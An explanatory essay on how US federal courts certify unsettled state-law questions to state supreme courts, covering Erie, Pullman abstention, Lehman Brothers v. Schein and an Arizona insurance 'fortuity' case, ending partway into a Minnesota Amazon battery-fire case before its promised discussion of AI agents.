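# Certified questions: how courts send unsettled law to the court with the final say, and whether AI agents could do the same

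## Why federal courts must decide unsettled state law, and their three options

Certification is a procedure by which one court formally asks another court a question, called a certified question, about that other court's law. In the United States, the asking court is usually a federal court, and the answering court is usually a state's highest court. The asking court keeps the case while it waits, then applies the answer to the parties before it.

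The procedure exists because the United States has two sets of courts. Each state has its own, with a highest court that has the final say on that state's law. In the federal system, district courts hold the trials, regional courts of appeals (most of them numbered "circuits" that cover several states each) review their rulings, and the US Supreme Court sits at the top. Most of the law on contracts, accidents, insurance and property is state law, but federal judges often have to apply it. This happens mainly through diversity jurisdiction, the power of federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states, which exists because outsiders feared prejudice in a state's own courts. A defendant in a state court can often move ("remove") such a case to federal court, and a plaintiff with a federal claim can attach a related state claim to it. Insurance disputes are a typical example.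 State law governs the policies, but the sums are often large and the insurer and the policyholder often come from different states, as Reppas, Snidow and colleagues (2022) point out in a paper for an American Bar Association conference.

### The Erie rule

Until 1938 federal judges had considerable freedom in these cases. In *Swift v. Tyson* (1842) the Supreme Court held that they must follow a state's statutes and its courts' rulings on local matters such as title to land. On questions of "general" law, which included ordinary contracts and commercial dealings, they could decide the right rule for themselves, even if the state's courts had ruled otherwise.

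That freedom ended with the Supreme Court's *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). Tompkins, a citizen of Pennsylvania, was walking on a footpath beside the railway in that state when something projecting from a passing freight train struck him. He sued in a federal court in New York, where the railroad was incorporated. The railroad argued that under Pennsylvania law, as the state's highest court had declared it, anyone who walked along the tracks was a trespasser, to whom it was liable only for wanton or wilful negligence. The federal appeals court upheld a jury's award of $30,000 without deciding whether the railroad was right about Pennsylvania law, because it considered liability for such accidents a matter of general law.

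The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote the opinion, relied partly on history. A 1789 statute required federal courts to treat "the laws of the several States" as rules of decision, and a scholar had shown from the original document that the phrase was meant to include unwritten law. Brandeis also pointed to the effects of *Swift*. A Kentucky taxi company had wanted the exclusive right to solicit passengers at the Bowling Green railway station, but knew that Kentucky's common law (law made by judges through their decisions) would void the contract. It reincorporated in Tennessee, signed the contract there, sued its Kentucky rival in federal court as an out-of-state company, and won. Rights thus depended on which court heard the case, and only the out-of-state party could choose the court. More fundamentally, Brandeis reasoned that neither Congress nor the federal courts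 have constitutional power to make common law for a state. "There is no federal general common law", he wrote. Where the federal Constitution and acts of Congress do not govern, a federal court must apply state law, including state law as declared by the state's highest court.

The *Erie* rule settles whose law applies, but it gives a federal judge much less help when the state's highest court has not ruled on a question or has ruled unclearly. *Erie* itself raised this problem. Tompkins denied that Pennsylvania's courts had established the rule the railroad relied on, and his lawyers said the railroad's authority was a single decision that conflicted with the others. A federal court ordinarily cannot turn a case away because the state law is hard to determine. An opinion in *United Services Life Insurance v. Delaney*, a 1964 Texas insurance dispute, read the Supreme Court's *Meredith v.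 City of Winter Haven* (1943) as imposing a clear duty to decide such questions, except in a few exceptional classes of case.

### Unsettled law, and how a federal court predicts

Law is unsettled when the state's highest court has given no controlling decision on the point and other sources do not point clearly one way. Hauprich (2024), in *Case Brief*, describes a dispute over a North Carolina statute that required a life insurer to mail notice to the insured person's "last known post-office address in this State" before cancelling a policy for non-payment. Susan Whitmire separated from her husband in 2016 and moved from North Carolina to South Carolina. The insurer learned of the move from the Postal Service, wrote to both addresses and heard nothing, then sent its notices only to the new one. The policy lapsed in January 2017, and she died in March. Her husband claimed the benefits, arguing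 that no notice had gone to an address in North Carolina. The question was whether the statute required notice to an address where the insurer knew she no longer lived, and the federal district judge found hardly any North Carolina decisions that even cited the provision.

One option is for the federal court to predict how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this prediction an "Erie guess". According to Reppas and colleagues, judges usually look first at that court's past decisions for principles that might apply, and then at decisions of the state's lower appellate courts. In the Whitmire case, the district judge also consulted treatises and similar cases from other states, and concluded that "last known" should count for more than "in this State".

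The insurer won again on appeal, by two votes to one, in the Fourth Circuit's *Robert Whitmire v. Southern Farm Bureau Life Insurance Company* (2022). Judge Wynn, for the majority, read North Carolina's decisions as putting a statute's evident purpose above its literal words when the two conflict, and took the purpose here to be ensuring that policyholders actually heard of a cancellation. Judge Wilkinson agreed with the result but doubted that purpose could ever contradict text. Judge Richardson, in dissent, relied on other North Carolina decisions to hold that clear words control, and thought the legislature might have meant to protect only people who stayed in the state. The judges were therefore predicting both how the state's highest court would interpret this statute and how that court reads statutes in general. Disagreement about the second is harder to resolve because it will recur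 with other statutes.

North Carolina courts do not have to follow the Fourth Circuit's answer. Under the Erie rule, state law is what the state's highest court declares it to be, so a state judge may find a federal court's prediction persuasive or may disregard it. If North Carolina's highest court later reads the provision literally, both state and federal courts will have to follow that reading, though it would ordinarily come too late to affect Mr Whitmire's case. Reppas and colleagues write that an appeals court's prediction technically does not bind the district courts below it, but that district judges usually follow it anyway. A mistaken prediction can therefore last for years, though how common such mistakes are is disputed.

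### Abstention: a second lawsuit in state court

A federal court can also abstain, holding back while the parties litigate the state-law issue in state court. The most relevant form here is Pullman abstention, named after *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Pullman Co.* (1941). *Certification Statutes* (Eichelberger, 1984) recounts the facts of the case. The Texas commission had ordered that a conductor take charge of every railway sleeping car in the state. Until then, a porter had done that job on trains with only one sleeping car. The porters were black and the conductors white. The Pullman Company, the affected railroads and the porters challenged the order under both Texas law and the federal Constitution. The Texas statute allowed the commission to correct "abuses" in the railroad business, but it was unclear whether leaving a porter in charge counted as one.

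The Supreme Court held that the federal district court should not have answered that question itself, because a mistake in either direction would do harm. If the federal judges wrongly found that Texas law authorized the order, they would make an unnecessary constitutional ruling. If they wrongly found that it did not, they would block a valid state programme, and a later state decision could reopen the matter. A state court's ruling would remove the risk and might end the case without a constitutional decision.

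Abstention leads to a second lawsuit. The federal court stays its own case but keeps jurisdiction over it. The parties then go to a state trial court, often to request a declaratory judgment (a ruling that states the law without ordering anyone to do anything), and must usually appeal to the state's highest court to get an authoritative answer. Afterwards, anyone who has reserved the federal issues can return to the federal court for a decision on them, which can also be appealed. Eichelberger cites cases that took six and seven years to reach a final decision, and another that a court dismissed as moot eight years after the abstention order. These are selected examples and probably among the worst, but the delay follows from the procedure itself. In a case about voting or free speech, the delay can make plaintiffs lose the right they sued to protect, which is why the Supreme Court has been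 reluctant to approve abstention in such cases.

Federal courts still use the doctrine, even in election cases. After the November 2024 election for a seat on North Carolina's highest court, the candidate Jefferson Griffin asked state courts to overturn the state election board's rejection of his challenges to certain ballots. The board removed the cases to federal court because the relief he wanted might violate federal civil rights law, and the district judge sent them back. In *Griffin v. North Carolina State Board of Elections* (2025), the Fourth Circuit approved abstention in the case that was still live and named *Pullman* as the right ground for it. The two sides read the state's election statutes in opposite ways, and neither had a North Carolina appellate decision that clearly settled the matter. The Fourth Circuit also told the district judge to keep jurisdiction over the federal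 issues in case any remained after the state proceedings.

Pullman abstention is narrow, however. As the Fourth Circuit described the test, a case must involve an unclear issue of state law whose resolution could remove or reshape a federal constitutional issue. Like most diversity cases, the Whitmires' insurance dispute involved no federal issue.

### Certification, from Florida to almost every state

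Certification sends the unclear question directly to the state's highest court, so the parties don't have to file a new suit and appeal it through the lower state courts. In November, the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, certified a question about an arbitration agreement whose validity depended on a Mississippi statute. The judges found the statute ambiguous, and no Mississippi court had addressed the point, so they asked the Mississippi Supreme Court rather than risk misreading state law. Eichelberger judged that certification also takes time but usually delays a case much less than abstention does.

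The idea began in Florida in 1945, seven years after *Erie*, when the legislature passed a statute letting federal appellate courts send doubtful questions of Florida law to the Florida Supreme Court and letting that court make rules for receiving them. For fifteen years the Florida court made no rules and no federal court sent a question.

Certification drew attention with the Supreme Court's *Clay v. Sun Insurance Office Limited* (1960). Clay bought a policy in Illinois that insured his personal property against "all risks" anywhere in the world, then moved to Florida. In the winter of 1954–55, some of his property there was stolen or damaged. The insurer refused to pay, arguing that the policy did not cover damage by the policyholder's own wife. Clay sued more than two years later, although the policy required any suit within twelve months. A Florida statute made such shortened time limits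 void, and a jury awarded him $6,800. The Fifth Circuit, which then covered Florida, reversed. It held that the federal Constitution barred Florida from applying its statute to a contract made in Illinois, without first deciding whether the statute applied to such a contract.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, thought the lower court should have settled the questions of Florida law before the constitutional one. No constitutional question would arise if the Florida statute did not apply to Clay's policy, or if the policy did not cover what his wife had done. The Fifth Circuit had itself indicated that it could not make a confident guess about the statute. Frankfurter pointed to the unused certification procedure, credited the Florida legislature with "rare foresight", and said the lack of rules need not stop the Florida court from taking a question. The Supreme Court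 sent the case back so that the lower court could settle the state questions.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the three dissenters, said the state questions bordered on the frivolous because the statute was plain, an experienced Florida trial judge had applied it, and the state's attorney general had appeared in the case to defend that reading. He would have decided all the issues at once. He objected less to the procedure than to its use on a question he thought already had an answer, and critics of certification have raised the same objection ever since.

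The Florida court adopted its rules in 1961, and in 1963 the US Supreme Court sent it questions in two cases. Other states were slow to follow. *Certification Comes of Age* (Ripple and Gallagher, 2020) reports four states with a certification procedure in 1967, seven in 1971 and fifteen in 1976. By 1984 Eichelberger counted twenty-four, and a survey in 1995 found forty-three. The first uniform act, a model text for states to adopt, dates from 1967, but Ripple and Gallagher give more credit for the spread to *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974), in which the Supreme Court endorsed certification in general terms. The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit states imitating one another.

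Forty-eight states have a working procedure for certifying questions. North Carolina has none, and Missouri has a certification statute that its supreme court will not use, because the court held in 1990 that the state constitution gives it no jurisdiction to answer federal courts' questions. The usual statement that every state but North Carolina has a procedure counts Missouri. The figure of forty-eight comes from adding the five states that have adopted procedures since 1995 to that year's survey, which left Missouri out because of the 1990 ruling.

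North Carolina has no certification procedure. In a 2008 Duke Law Journal note, Eisenberg suggested that earlier proposals to create one may have failed because decisions of the state's highest court on its own jurisdiction seem to cast doubt on whether it could constitutionally answer certified questions. He thought the doubt was mistaken, and proposed a constitutional amendment if the court disagreed. A later bill died in committee. Hauprich wrote in 2024 that federal courts still had no way to put a question to the state's highest court, and no statute or rule appears to have changed that by October 2026. The Whitmire and Griffin cases both arose in North Carolina, so the federal judges could not certify a question in either. They predicted state law in one and abstained in the other.

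## The procedure step by step under the uniform acts and state rules

Arizona, unlike North Carolina, has a certification statute, and a recent insurance dispute there has gone through every stage of the procedure except a final judgment. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arizona and much of the western United States, described the facts in its order in *Industrial Park Center LLC v. Great Northern Insurance Company* (2025). The plaintiff, which trades as Mainspring, owns a commercial building in Tempe. From 1990 it leased part of the building to a seafood wholesaler, which hosed down the floor and an outside staircase throughout each working day. In 2010 engineers found cracked and crumbling concrete and blamed water in the soil underneath. Mainspring did almost everything they recommended but skipped some optional measures, such as a waterproof floor coating, and it changed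 the lease to make the tenant pay for the damage. In January 2022 it discovered that the wall panels behind the staircase had decayed so badly that the building was no longer structurally sound.

Mainspring claimed on its all-risk property policy, which covers any accidental loss that the policy does not specifically exclude. Great Northern, the insurer, refused to pay, relying on exclusions for wear and tear and for settling, among others. Mainspring sued in a state court, and the case moved to federal court under diversity jurisdiction.

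In federal court the dispute was instead over whether the loss was "fortuitous," which means roughly that it happened by chance. Insurance covers only fortuitous losses, even if the policy does not say so. In *Industrial Park Center LLC v. Great Northern Insurance Company et al* (2024), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona granted the insurer summary judgment, which is judgment without a trial. He saw nothing to suggest that Mainspring had known the damage would happen or had caused it on purpose. But he thought the damage was reasonably foreseeable and almost certain while the tenant kept washing the floor, so the loss was not fortuitous. He also awarded the insurer $198,234 in legal fees. Mainspring appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed that no Arizona appellate court had ever defined "fortuitous."

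### Who may ask

The district judge could have certified the question to the Arizona Supreme Court himself. In *Staker & Parson Companies v. Scottsdale Insurance Co.* (2024), that court answered questions from a federal district judge in Utah.

A federal district judge cannot certify a question to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Under the state constitution and the court's Rule 500.27, it takes questions only from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the highest courts of other states. The *Practice Handbook on Certification of State Law Questions* (2016), a guide for lawyers by the Advisory Group to the New York State and Federal Judicial Council, describes two ways to get the case to a federal appeals court early, so that court can certify the question. If a ruling turns on a controlling question of law about which there is real room for disagreement,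 and an immediate appeal could end the case sooner, the district judge can ask the appeals court to hear that appeal. The judge can also enter a final judgment on one claim or one party, which the loser can appeal while the rest of the case goes on.

The first route is hard to complete because the district judge has to allow the appeal, the appeals court has to accept it and then decide to certify, and the New York court has to agree to answer. But New York's high court did answer a question that arrived this way in *Landoil Resources v. Alexander & Alexander* (1990).

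New York is in the minority in not accepting questions from federal district courts. By the handbook's count, thirty-six of the fifty jurisdictions with a procedure (including the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico) accept questions from any federal district court. Seventeen accept them from every kind of federal court, including bankruptcy courts. A 1995 study by Jona Goldschmidt, quoted in the handbook, found that state courts outside New York answered more questions from district courts than from federal appeals courts.

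Some of the variety comes from the two uniform acts, which states often alter when they adopt them. The 1967 act provided for questions from federal courts and, as an option, from the appellate courts of other states. Hart and Neureiter's *Certification to the State Supreme Courts in the Tenth Circuit* compares the rules of Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming, the six states in that circuit. New Mexico and Oklahoma modelled their statutes on the broader 1995 act, and their highest courts can take questions from federal courts, other states' appellate courts, Native American tribes, Canada and its provinces, and Mexico and its states. Kansas takes them from federal courts and the appellate courts of other states, while Colorado and Utah provide for questions from federal courts. Wyoming also takes them from its own lower courts and state agencies.

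The wider provisions have had little use. Hart, a former justice of the Colorado Supreme Court, and Neureiter, a federal magistrate judge, looked at the sixty-two cases those six high courts accepted between 2015 and 2025. All but one came from a federal court, and the exception was a question from a Wyoming trial court to Wyoming's own supreme court. Neither New Mexico nor Oklahoma accepted a question from a tribe or foreign court, although both states had invited them.

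### Determinative questions

All of these rules limit the procedure to questions that matter to the outcome, usually called determinative questions. Arizona's statute covers a question that "may be determinative of the cause" if no decision of the state's supreme court or intermediate appellate courts controls it. New York's constitution uses nearly the same words. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has its own stricter rule and certifies questions that "will control the outcome" of a case.

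Under the Arizona formula, it is enough that the answer "may" be decisive. If Mainspring's loss was not fortuitous, its claim for breach of contract would fail, but if it was, the insurer could still try to prove that an exclusion applied. Mainspring had also sued the insurer for handling its claim in bad faith, and the Ninth Circuit noted that fortuity had no bearing on that. The judges still held the question eligible because it could decide the contract claim.

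That is a generous reading of "the cause" if the word means the whole lawsuit. The 1967 uniform act, like Arizona's statute, refers to a question that may determine the cause. The 1995 act changed the text so that the answer need only be one that may determine an issue in the pending litigation. The change matters most in large cases with many claims, where a single question of state law could rarely settle everything.

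States also differ over which existing law prevents a court from certifying a question. In Colorado, only a controlling decision of the state's supreme court does. In Kansas and Arizona, a decision of the intermediate appeals court is enough. In New Mexico and Oklahoma, a controlling statute or constitutional provision also prevents certification. A federal judge in Denver may therefore be able to certify a question that the Colorado Court of Appeals has already decided, while a federal judge in Kansas facing a similar ruling from that state's appeals court would have to follow it or predict that the state's supreme court would reject it.

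### The request and the order

Either side can ask for certification, and judges can raise it themselves. In the Second Circuit, a party may file a motion at any time after the appeal begins or make the request in its brief. The judges who handle motions normally pass the request to the panel that will decide the appeal, so the parties have usually fully briefed and argued the case before they learn whether part of it will go to another court. To avoid this, a party can ask the court to decide the motion early and pause the briefing, but the court need not do either.

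A party that waits to see who wins before asking for certification risks being refused. In *Boyd Rosene & Associates v. Kansas Municipal Gas Agency* (1999), a party asked the Tenth Circuit to certify a question of Oklahoma law after two district court decisions and three appellate ones. The judges refused because certifying it so late would waste the effort already spent. Hart and Neureiter report that the Tenth Circuit rarely grants a request first made after a loss in the district court. A party that asked the district judge and was refused is in a better position, because the appeals court will consider the request afresh.

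The asking court decides how to phrase the question it sends. The Second Circuit may take a party's draft, change it or write its own. In Mainspring's case, the Ninth Circuit asked whether damage is fortuitous when, based on what the policyholder knew when the policy issued, it was reasonably foreseeable that the damage was almost certain to occur without certain preventive measures. This wording closely follows the district judge's reasoning, which later caused some difficulty.

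The rest of the order, which the Ninth Circuit filed on 23 December 2025, shows what an answering court needs. Several pages describe the building, the engineers' reports, the lease and the refused claim. The judges then explain why the question is eligible under the Arizona statute and why they would rather ask the Arizona court than decide it themselves. They say that the Arizona court may modify or expand the question, and that if it declines to answer, they will decide the point as they believe an Arizona court would.

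At the end of the order, the Ninth Circuit directed its clerk to send a certified copy to the Arizona Supreme Court. The judges took the appeal off their list of cases awaiting decision but kept jurisdiction over it. The parties had to report back within fourteen days of the Arizona court's decision to accept or reject the question, and again within fourteen days of any opinion.

### Record, briefs, fee and argument

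The Arizona Supreme Court's docket in *Industrial Park Center v Great Northern Insurance* lists the steps that followed. On 6 January 2026 the court wrote to the Ninth Circuit, which sent the record (the documents and evidence from the case) the same day. On 23 January the Arizona court asked for more material, which arrived four days later. Mainspring then filed a transcript. On 3 March the justices accepted the question and ordered oral argument.

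Arizona's justices had therefore looked beyond the order before deciding to take the case. New York's high court usually relies only on what the asking court sends. It has no procedure for parties to file a motion to accept or reject the question, so anyone who wants to influence that decision must go through the asking court.

Both sides in the Arizona case filed briefs of up to twenty pages on the same day, 23 March. On an ordinary appeal the losing party writes first and the winner responds, but here neither side had yet won or lost before the Arizona court. The court ordered the parties to split the $495 filing fee equally. The insurer's lead lawyer practised in Los Angeles and needed the court's permission to appear.

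The State of Arizona also took part as an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", a non-party that gives its views on the law. Its attorney general's office filed a brief supporting neither side, and the insurer filed a response. The justices heard argument on 21 May.

### The answer and the power to reword the question

Justice Clint Bolick wrote the opinion for all seven justices, issued on 1 September 2026 and reproduced in full in LAW.co's *Industrial Park Center v. Great Northern Insurance* (2026). The justices accepted the Ninth Circuit's invitation to change the question because its wording assumed that the damage was foreseeable and almost certain, which the parties still disputed. Summary judgment is proper only when no important fact is in real dispute, so a "yes" or "no" might have seemed to endorse one side's version. The justices only defined a fortuitous loss and left the jury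 or judge deciding the facts to apply the definition.

They took the definition from the *Restatement (First) of Contracts*, a 1932 summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, which Arizona courts generally follow where the state has no law of its own. An event is fortuitous if, so far as the parties to the contract know, it depends on chance. A foreseeable loss can still pass this test. It fails only if the policyholder knew, when the cover began, that the damaging event had already happened, was under way or was certain to happen, with no significant contingency left.

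The insurer had argued that a test based on the policyholder's own knowledge would give the policyholder too much control. Bolick replied that Arizona's earlier insurance decisions already distinguished between knowing of a risk and intending harm, and that insurers could protect themselves by assessing a risk before accepting it, declining it or clearly excluding it. The insurer's test would leave people unable to insure against risks they could reasonably foresee, which are the risks people buy insurance for.

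The district judge in the Arizona case took his test from *Ingenco Holdings v. Ace American Insurance* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit predicted how Washington's supreme court would define fortuity. The Arizona justices rejected the test as inconsistent with the doctrine, but their ruling does not settle the question under Washington law.

Answering courts can also reword a question to make it more specific. In *Wildenstein & Co. v. Wallis* (1992), the Second Circuit asked New York's high court whether the state's rule against perpetuities, which limits how long someone can tie up property, applied to certain rights to buy or sell personal property. The New York judges declined to answer the question in that general form and ruled only that the rights Wildenstein held in that case were not subject to the rule. In *In re Southeast Banking Corp.* (1999), another federal appeals court asked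 what contract language New York law required, and the New York court gave a general framework because the question was not suited to a yes-or-no answer.

The power to reword is useful because the asking court has to frame its question before it knows what the law is, and a question built on a mistaken legal assumption may have no good answer. The 1995 uniform act expressly gives the answering court this power, which the 1967 act did not. In Mainspring's case, the Arizona court used it to reject the foreseeability test without taking a position on whether the damage had been foreseeable. But when a question is reworded, the asking court may get an answer to a question it did not ask, and then has to work out how the new rule applies.

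### Is the answer an advisory opinion?

An advisory opinion is a court's statement of the law outside a live dispute that it has power to decide. Many American courts are not allowed to issue them. The concern is that judges who state the law without real facts and opposing parties are more likely to get it wrong, and are doing work closer to a legislature's than a court's.

An answer to a certified question has some of the same features. The answering court enters no judgment and cannot order either party to do anything. It also depends on another court's account of the facts. The Arizona justices took the facts from the Ninth Circuit's order and acknowledged that the record might change as the case went on.

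Part of the objection is that the court lacks the power to answer. The 1990 Missouri ruling, which *Interactive Judicial Federalism* (Kaye and Weissman, 2000) identifies as *Grantham v. Missouri Department of Corrections*, rested on a related ground. New York avoided the problem by amending its constitution in 1985, before its high court took any questions. In Arizona, Bolick cited both the state constitution and the certification statute as the source of the court's jurisdiction. Express authority of this kind settles the question of power, but the worry about ruling in the abstract remains.

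The reply to that worry is that a certified question comes from a real dispute between opposing parties, though one pending in another court. Several parts of the procedure keep it tied to that dispute. The question must be determinative, which excludes points that would make no difference to the case. If the parties settle before New York's court answers, the Second Circuit dismisses the appeal and withdraws the question. New York's judges have also objected to questions with a "theoretical quality", and the *Wildenstein* answer kept strictly to the rights in dispute.

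Arizona's answer is more open to the objection, since it is a general definition that the justices did not apply to Mainspring's building. But the appeal depended on that definition, because the judgment for the insurer rested on the view that a foreseeable, almost certain loss is not fortuitous. I would find the objection stronger if the Arizona court had defined a term that didn't affect any ruling in the case.

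### What the answer binds, and the return of the case

Under *Erie*, the answer binds the Ninth Circuit. It binds the parties through the federal court's judgment, and the insurer can no longer argue in this case that foreseeability alone defeats the claim.

The effect on other people's cases is much larger. The Ninth Circuit's judges noted that every insurance policy carries the fortuity requirement, and that the definition might also affect betting contracts, guaranties and warranties. If they had defined the term themselves in a published opinion, they said, district courts across the circuit would have had to follow it, even if the result was contrary to Arizona's public policy. Reppas and colleagues, by contrast, describe an appeals court's prediction as technically not binding on district courts, but even then a wrong prediction would have affected many cases besides Mainspring's.

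Arizona courts treat these answers as ordinary precedent. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit sent questions to the Arizona Supreme Court in a dispute between two investment companies and a title insurer, and the court answered early in 2017. Bolick's 2026 opinion cites that answer, alongside decisions in ordinary appeals, for the rule that courts read an ambiguous insurance contract against the insurer.

When the answer arrives, the asking court resumes the appeal. The Second Circuit may first ask the parties for further briefs on what the answer means for the case. In the title insurance dispute, the Ninth Circuit's *Equity Income Partners, LP v. Chicago Title Insurance Company* (2017) lists only one oral argument, in March 2016, four months before the court sent its questions to Arizona. The judges resumed the case on 3 March 2017.

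The answer favoured Mainspring. Ferguson (2026) reported on 19 October, in *9th Circ. Renews Coverage Suit Under Ariz. 'Fortuity' Test*, that the Ninth Circuit had revived its $2.7 million suit over the water damage. That was about seven weeks after the Arizona opinion and more than four years after Mainspring's insurer first refused to pay.

The suit is still unresolved. Under Arizona's definition, the main question about fortuity is what Mainspring knew when coverage began. The district judge has said that nothing in the record suggested Mainspring knew the loss would occur, so the insurer will probably struggle to win on that ground again. The insurer can still rely on the exclusions it cited in 2022, for wear and tear and for settling, but it will have to prove that they apply.

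## When a question is unsettled enough to ask: Lehman Brothers v. Schein and later tests

Mainspring's appeal was an easy case to certify because both sides agreed that no Arizona appellate court had defined the disputed word. Usually there is some state law, and judges disagree about whether it is enough to answer the question. State statutes and rules set out when a federal court may ask, but they leave federal judges to decide whether to ask. The Supreme Court's main guidance on that choice comes from Lehman Brothers v. Schein, a dispute over a leaked earnings forecast.

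### The Lum's leak

In *Lehman Brothers v. Schein*, Justice Douglas (1974) set out the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them. Lum's was a Florida corporation with its headquarters in Miami. Before the public knew, its president, Chasen, told Simon, a representative of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, that the company's earnings would be disappointing. Simon told an employee of Investors Diversified Services (IDS), an investment company. The next day IDS and some related funds sold 83,000 Lum's shares at about $17.50 each. The exchanges halted trading later that day, and when it resumed the shares opened at $14. The sellers got about $290,000 more than they would have at the reopening price.

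Shareholders of Lum's brought derivative suits, suing on the company's behalf to make everyone involved in the leak hand the profits to Lum's. They relied on *Diamond v. Oreamuno* (1969), in which New York's highest court treated inside information as a corporate asset, so that officers who traded on it had misused company property. The shareholders sued in a federal court in New York under diversity jurisdiction, but New York's rules for choosing between states' laws called for the law of the state where the company was incorporated, so Florida law governed.

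The district judge found that Florida's highest court had never considered the question. Several of the state's intermediate appeals courts had indicated that a complaint of this kind must allege both wrongdoing and damage to the corporation. Damage was a problem for the plaintiffs, since the leak had mainly hurt the people who bought the shares. The judge also thought the plaintiffs would lose even under *Diamond*, because Chasen, the only person in the case who owed duties to Lum's, had sold none of his own shares. The judge dismissed the suits in 1971.

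A divided Second Circuit reversed in 1973. The majority agreed that Florida law controlled but found no decisive Florida authority, so they turned to the law of other states, mainly New York. They concluded that a Florida court "would probably" apply *Diamond* to outsiders who had joined an insider in misusing corporate property. They found some support in other Florida decisions and thought the rule would discourage insider trading. The dissenting judge read Florida law differently and said the court should have certified the question to the Florida Supreme Court.

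The defendants followed that suggestion and asked for certification in their petition for rehearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's order accepting the case, *Lehman Bros. v. Schein* (1973), limited argument to whether the Second Circuit had erred by not certifying, so the justices did not have to decide what Florida law was.

Douglas agreed that the majority's rule would discourage insider trading. But under *Erie*, he wrote, Florida could choose the opposite rule unless federal law overrode it. A good policy argument for a rule is only weak evidence that a state has adopted it. He thought certification particularly suitable because the question was novel, Florida law was in "great unsettlement", and Florida was far from New York. On distance he quoted *Pullman*, in which the justices called themselves "outsiders" reading Texas law and put more trust in lower-court judges trained in it.

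He wrote that certification saves time, energy and resources in the long run and helps build "a cooperative judicial federalism", but that federal courts don't have to use it, even where state law is doubtful and the procedure is available. Its use "rests in the sound discretion of the federal court". The Supreme Court vacated the Second Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider whether to certify.

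Justice William Rehnquist, concurring, accepted all of Douglas's propositions but stressed how wide that discretion was. He reasoned that abstention concerns whether a federal court should use the jurisdiction Congress gave it, and that the federal courts need a single policy on that. He saw how a judge researches state law as a very different matter, and assumed that no justice would think of prescribing it. He thought certification in an ordinary diversity case was closer to research. Lower-court judges, he added, decide far more of these cases than the justices do and are at least as able to work out what Florida's courts have held.

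Rehnquist also considered that certification takes longer and costs more than a federal court's own ruling, because the parties have to file new briefs and pay the state court's costs. The defendants in this case had first requested it after more than two years of litigation. He accepted that certification was more likely to produce the correct answer. But he wrote that if a court believes it can resolve the issue with the research materials at hand, and makes the effort, a higher court should not disturb the result simply because certification was available. He voted to send the case back only because the Supreme Court had not previously given its views on certification.

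The Second Circuit then certified the question, and the Florida Supreme Court answered it in *Schein v. Chasen* (1975). The Florida court declined to adopt *Diamond* or to extend it to people in the position of IDS. It held that shareholders suing on a company's behalf had to show that the company had suffered damage. The Second Circuit's majority had predicted Florida law wrongly. The district judge, who had relied on Florida's intermediate courts, had reached the right result, as had the dissenting Second Circuit judge, whose reasoning the Florida court adopted.

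This is a problem for Rehnquist's test, because the majority had tried to resolve the issue from existing materials and believed it could. If the Supreme Court had applied his test strictly, a mistaken reading of Florida law would have stood. One case tells us little about how often confident predictions fail, but this one suggests that a judge's own confidence is a poor measure of whether the law is settled.

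### Difficult, novel and unsettled questions

Douglas listed novelty and unsettlement separately, but later judges often don't distinguish them. In *Berkley Regional Insurance Company v. John Doe Battery Manufacturer*, Judge Stras (2026) gave the question's novelty as his first reason for certifying it, citing an earlier decision that had certified a question because state law was "unsettled". Judges also sometimes treat a question's difficulty as a reason to ask. A question can have one of these three features without the others, and the case for asking is much stronger for some questions than for others.

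A question can be difficult even though the law is settled. To apply Arizona's new definition of a fortuitous loss, a judge or jury must work out what Mainspring knew when its cover began. That may be hard, but a second question to the Arizona justices would not help, because the difficulty is in the facts. As Douglas recalled, *Meredith* does not let a federal court send the parties to a new lawsuit merely because local law is hard to determine. The same point applies to certification, though to a lesser degree.

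Difficulty also depends on who is reading the law. A Florida judge may easily answer a Florida question that a New York judge finds hard. The "outsiders" argument in *Lehman* is therefore about difficulty, because distance makes a state's law harder to read without making it less settled.

A question can be novel, meaning that no court in the state has decided it, and still have a fairly clear answer. At the Lectern's *Ninth Circuit dissenter wanted to send insurance law question to the Supreme* (2025) describes the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Edleson v. Travel Insured International*. Edleson had bought insurance for a trip that was later cancelled because of COVID-19, and he wanted part of the premium back. The majority ruled for the insurer. It acknowledged that California courts had not addressed the issue directly, but other courts had reached the same conclusion under general insurance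 law. The dissenting judge was uncomfortable deciding the point without the California Supreme Court's help.

The majority's approach is reasonable if the other courts really agree, because there is then little reason to expect California to differ. It is riskier when the agreement is thin. In the Lum's case, the Second Circuit went wrong by borrowing a rule that New York's highest court had adopted only four years earlier.

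Law can also be unsettled on a point that courts have ruled on repeatedly. Horvitz & Levy, the California law firm that publishes At the Lectern, describes a life-insurance case in which the plaintiff had a claim, for breach of contract, only if certain California statutes applied. The dispute was over the phrase "issued or delivered". California's appeals courts had already interpreted that phrase in statutes on car insurance, but the Ninth Circuit found "some tension" in their decisions and sent the question to the state's supreme court. Reading more cases would not have helped the federal judges much, because their doubt came from the cases.

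Of the three, unsettled law gives the best reason to ask. A federal judge can deal with a difficult question by working harder, and with a novel one by reasoning from principles the state already accepts. But if the state's sources do not clearly support one answer, more research may not help, because nobody with authority has chosen one.

### The battery fire

Judge Stras of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, decided a case that raised a novel and unsettled question. Rochelle Zappa's phone would not hold a charge, so she bought a new battery on Amazon that the website labelled "Amazon's Choice". The seller, a Chinese company called Yishda, used Fulfillment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stored its goods, filled its orders and handled returns and customer service for a fee. An Amazon driver brought the battery to Zappa's door in an Amazon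 bag. Two weeks later she plugged in the phone at work and the battery burst into flames, causing $3,881,280 in damage.

Berkley Regional Insurance Company, which insured her employer, paid for the damage. It then sued Amazon, Yishda and the unknown manufacturer in Minnesota state court in the employer's place, as an insurer may after paying a claim. Amazon removed the case to federal court, and Berkley dropped its claims against the others. The remaining issue was whether Amazon was strictly liable, meaning liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The Minnesota Supreme Court had extended strict liability to retailers in 1970, but it had never considered whether it applied to a company that lists, stores and delivers goods that someone else sells.

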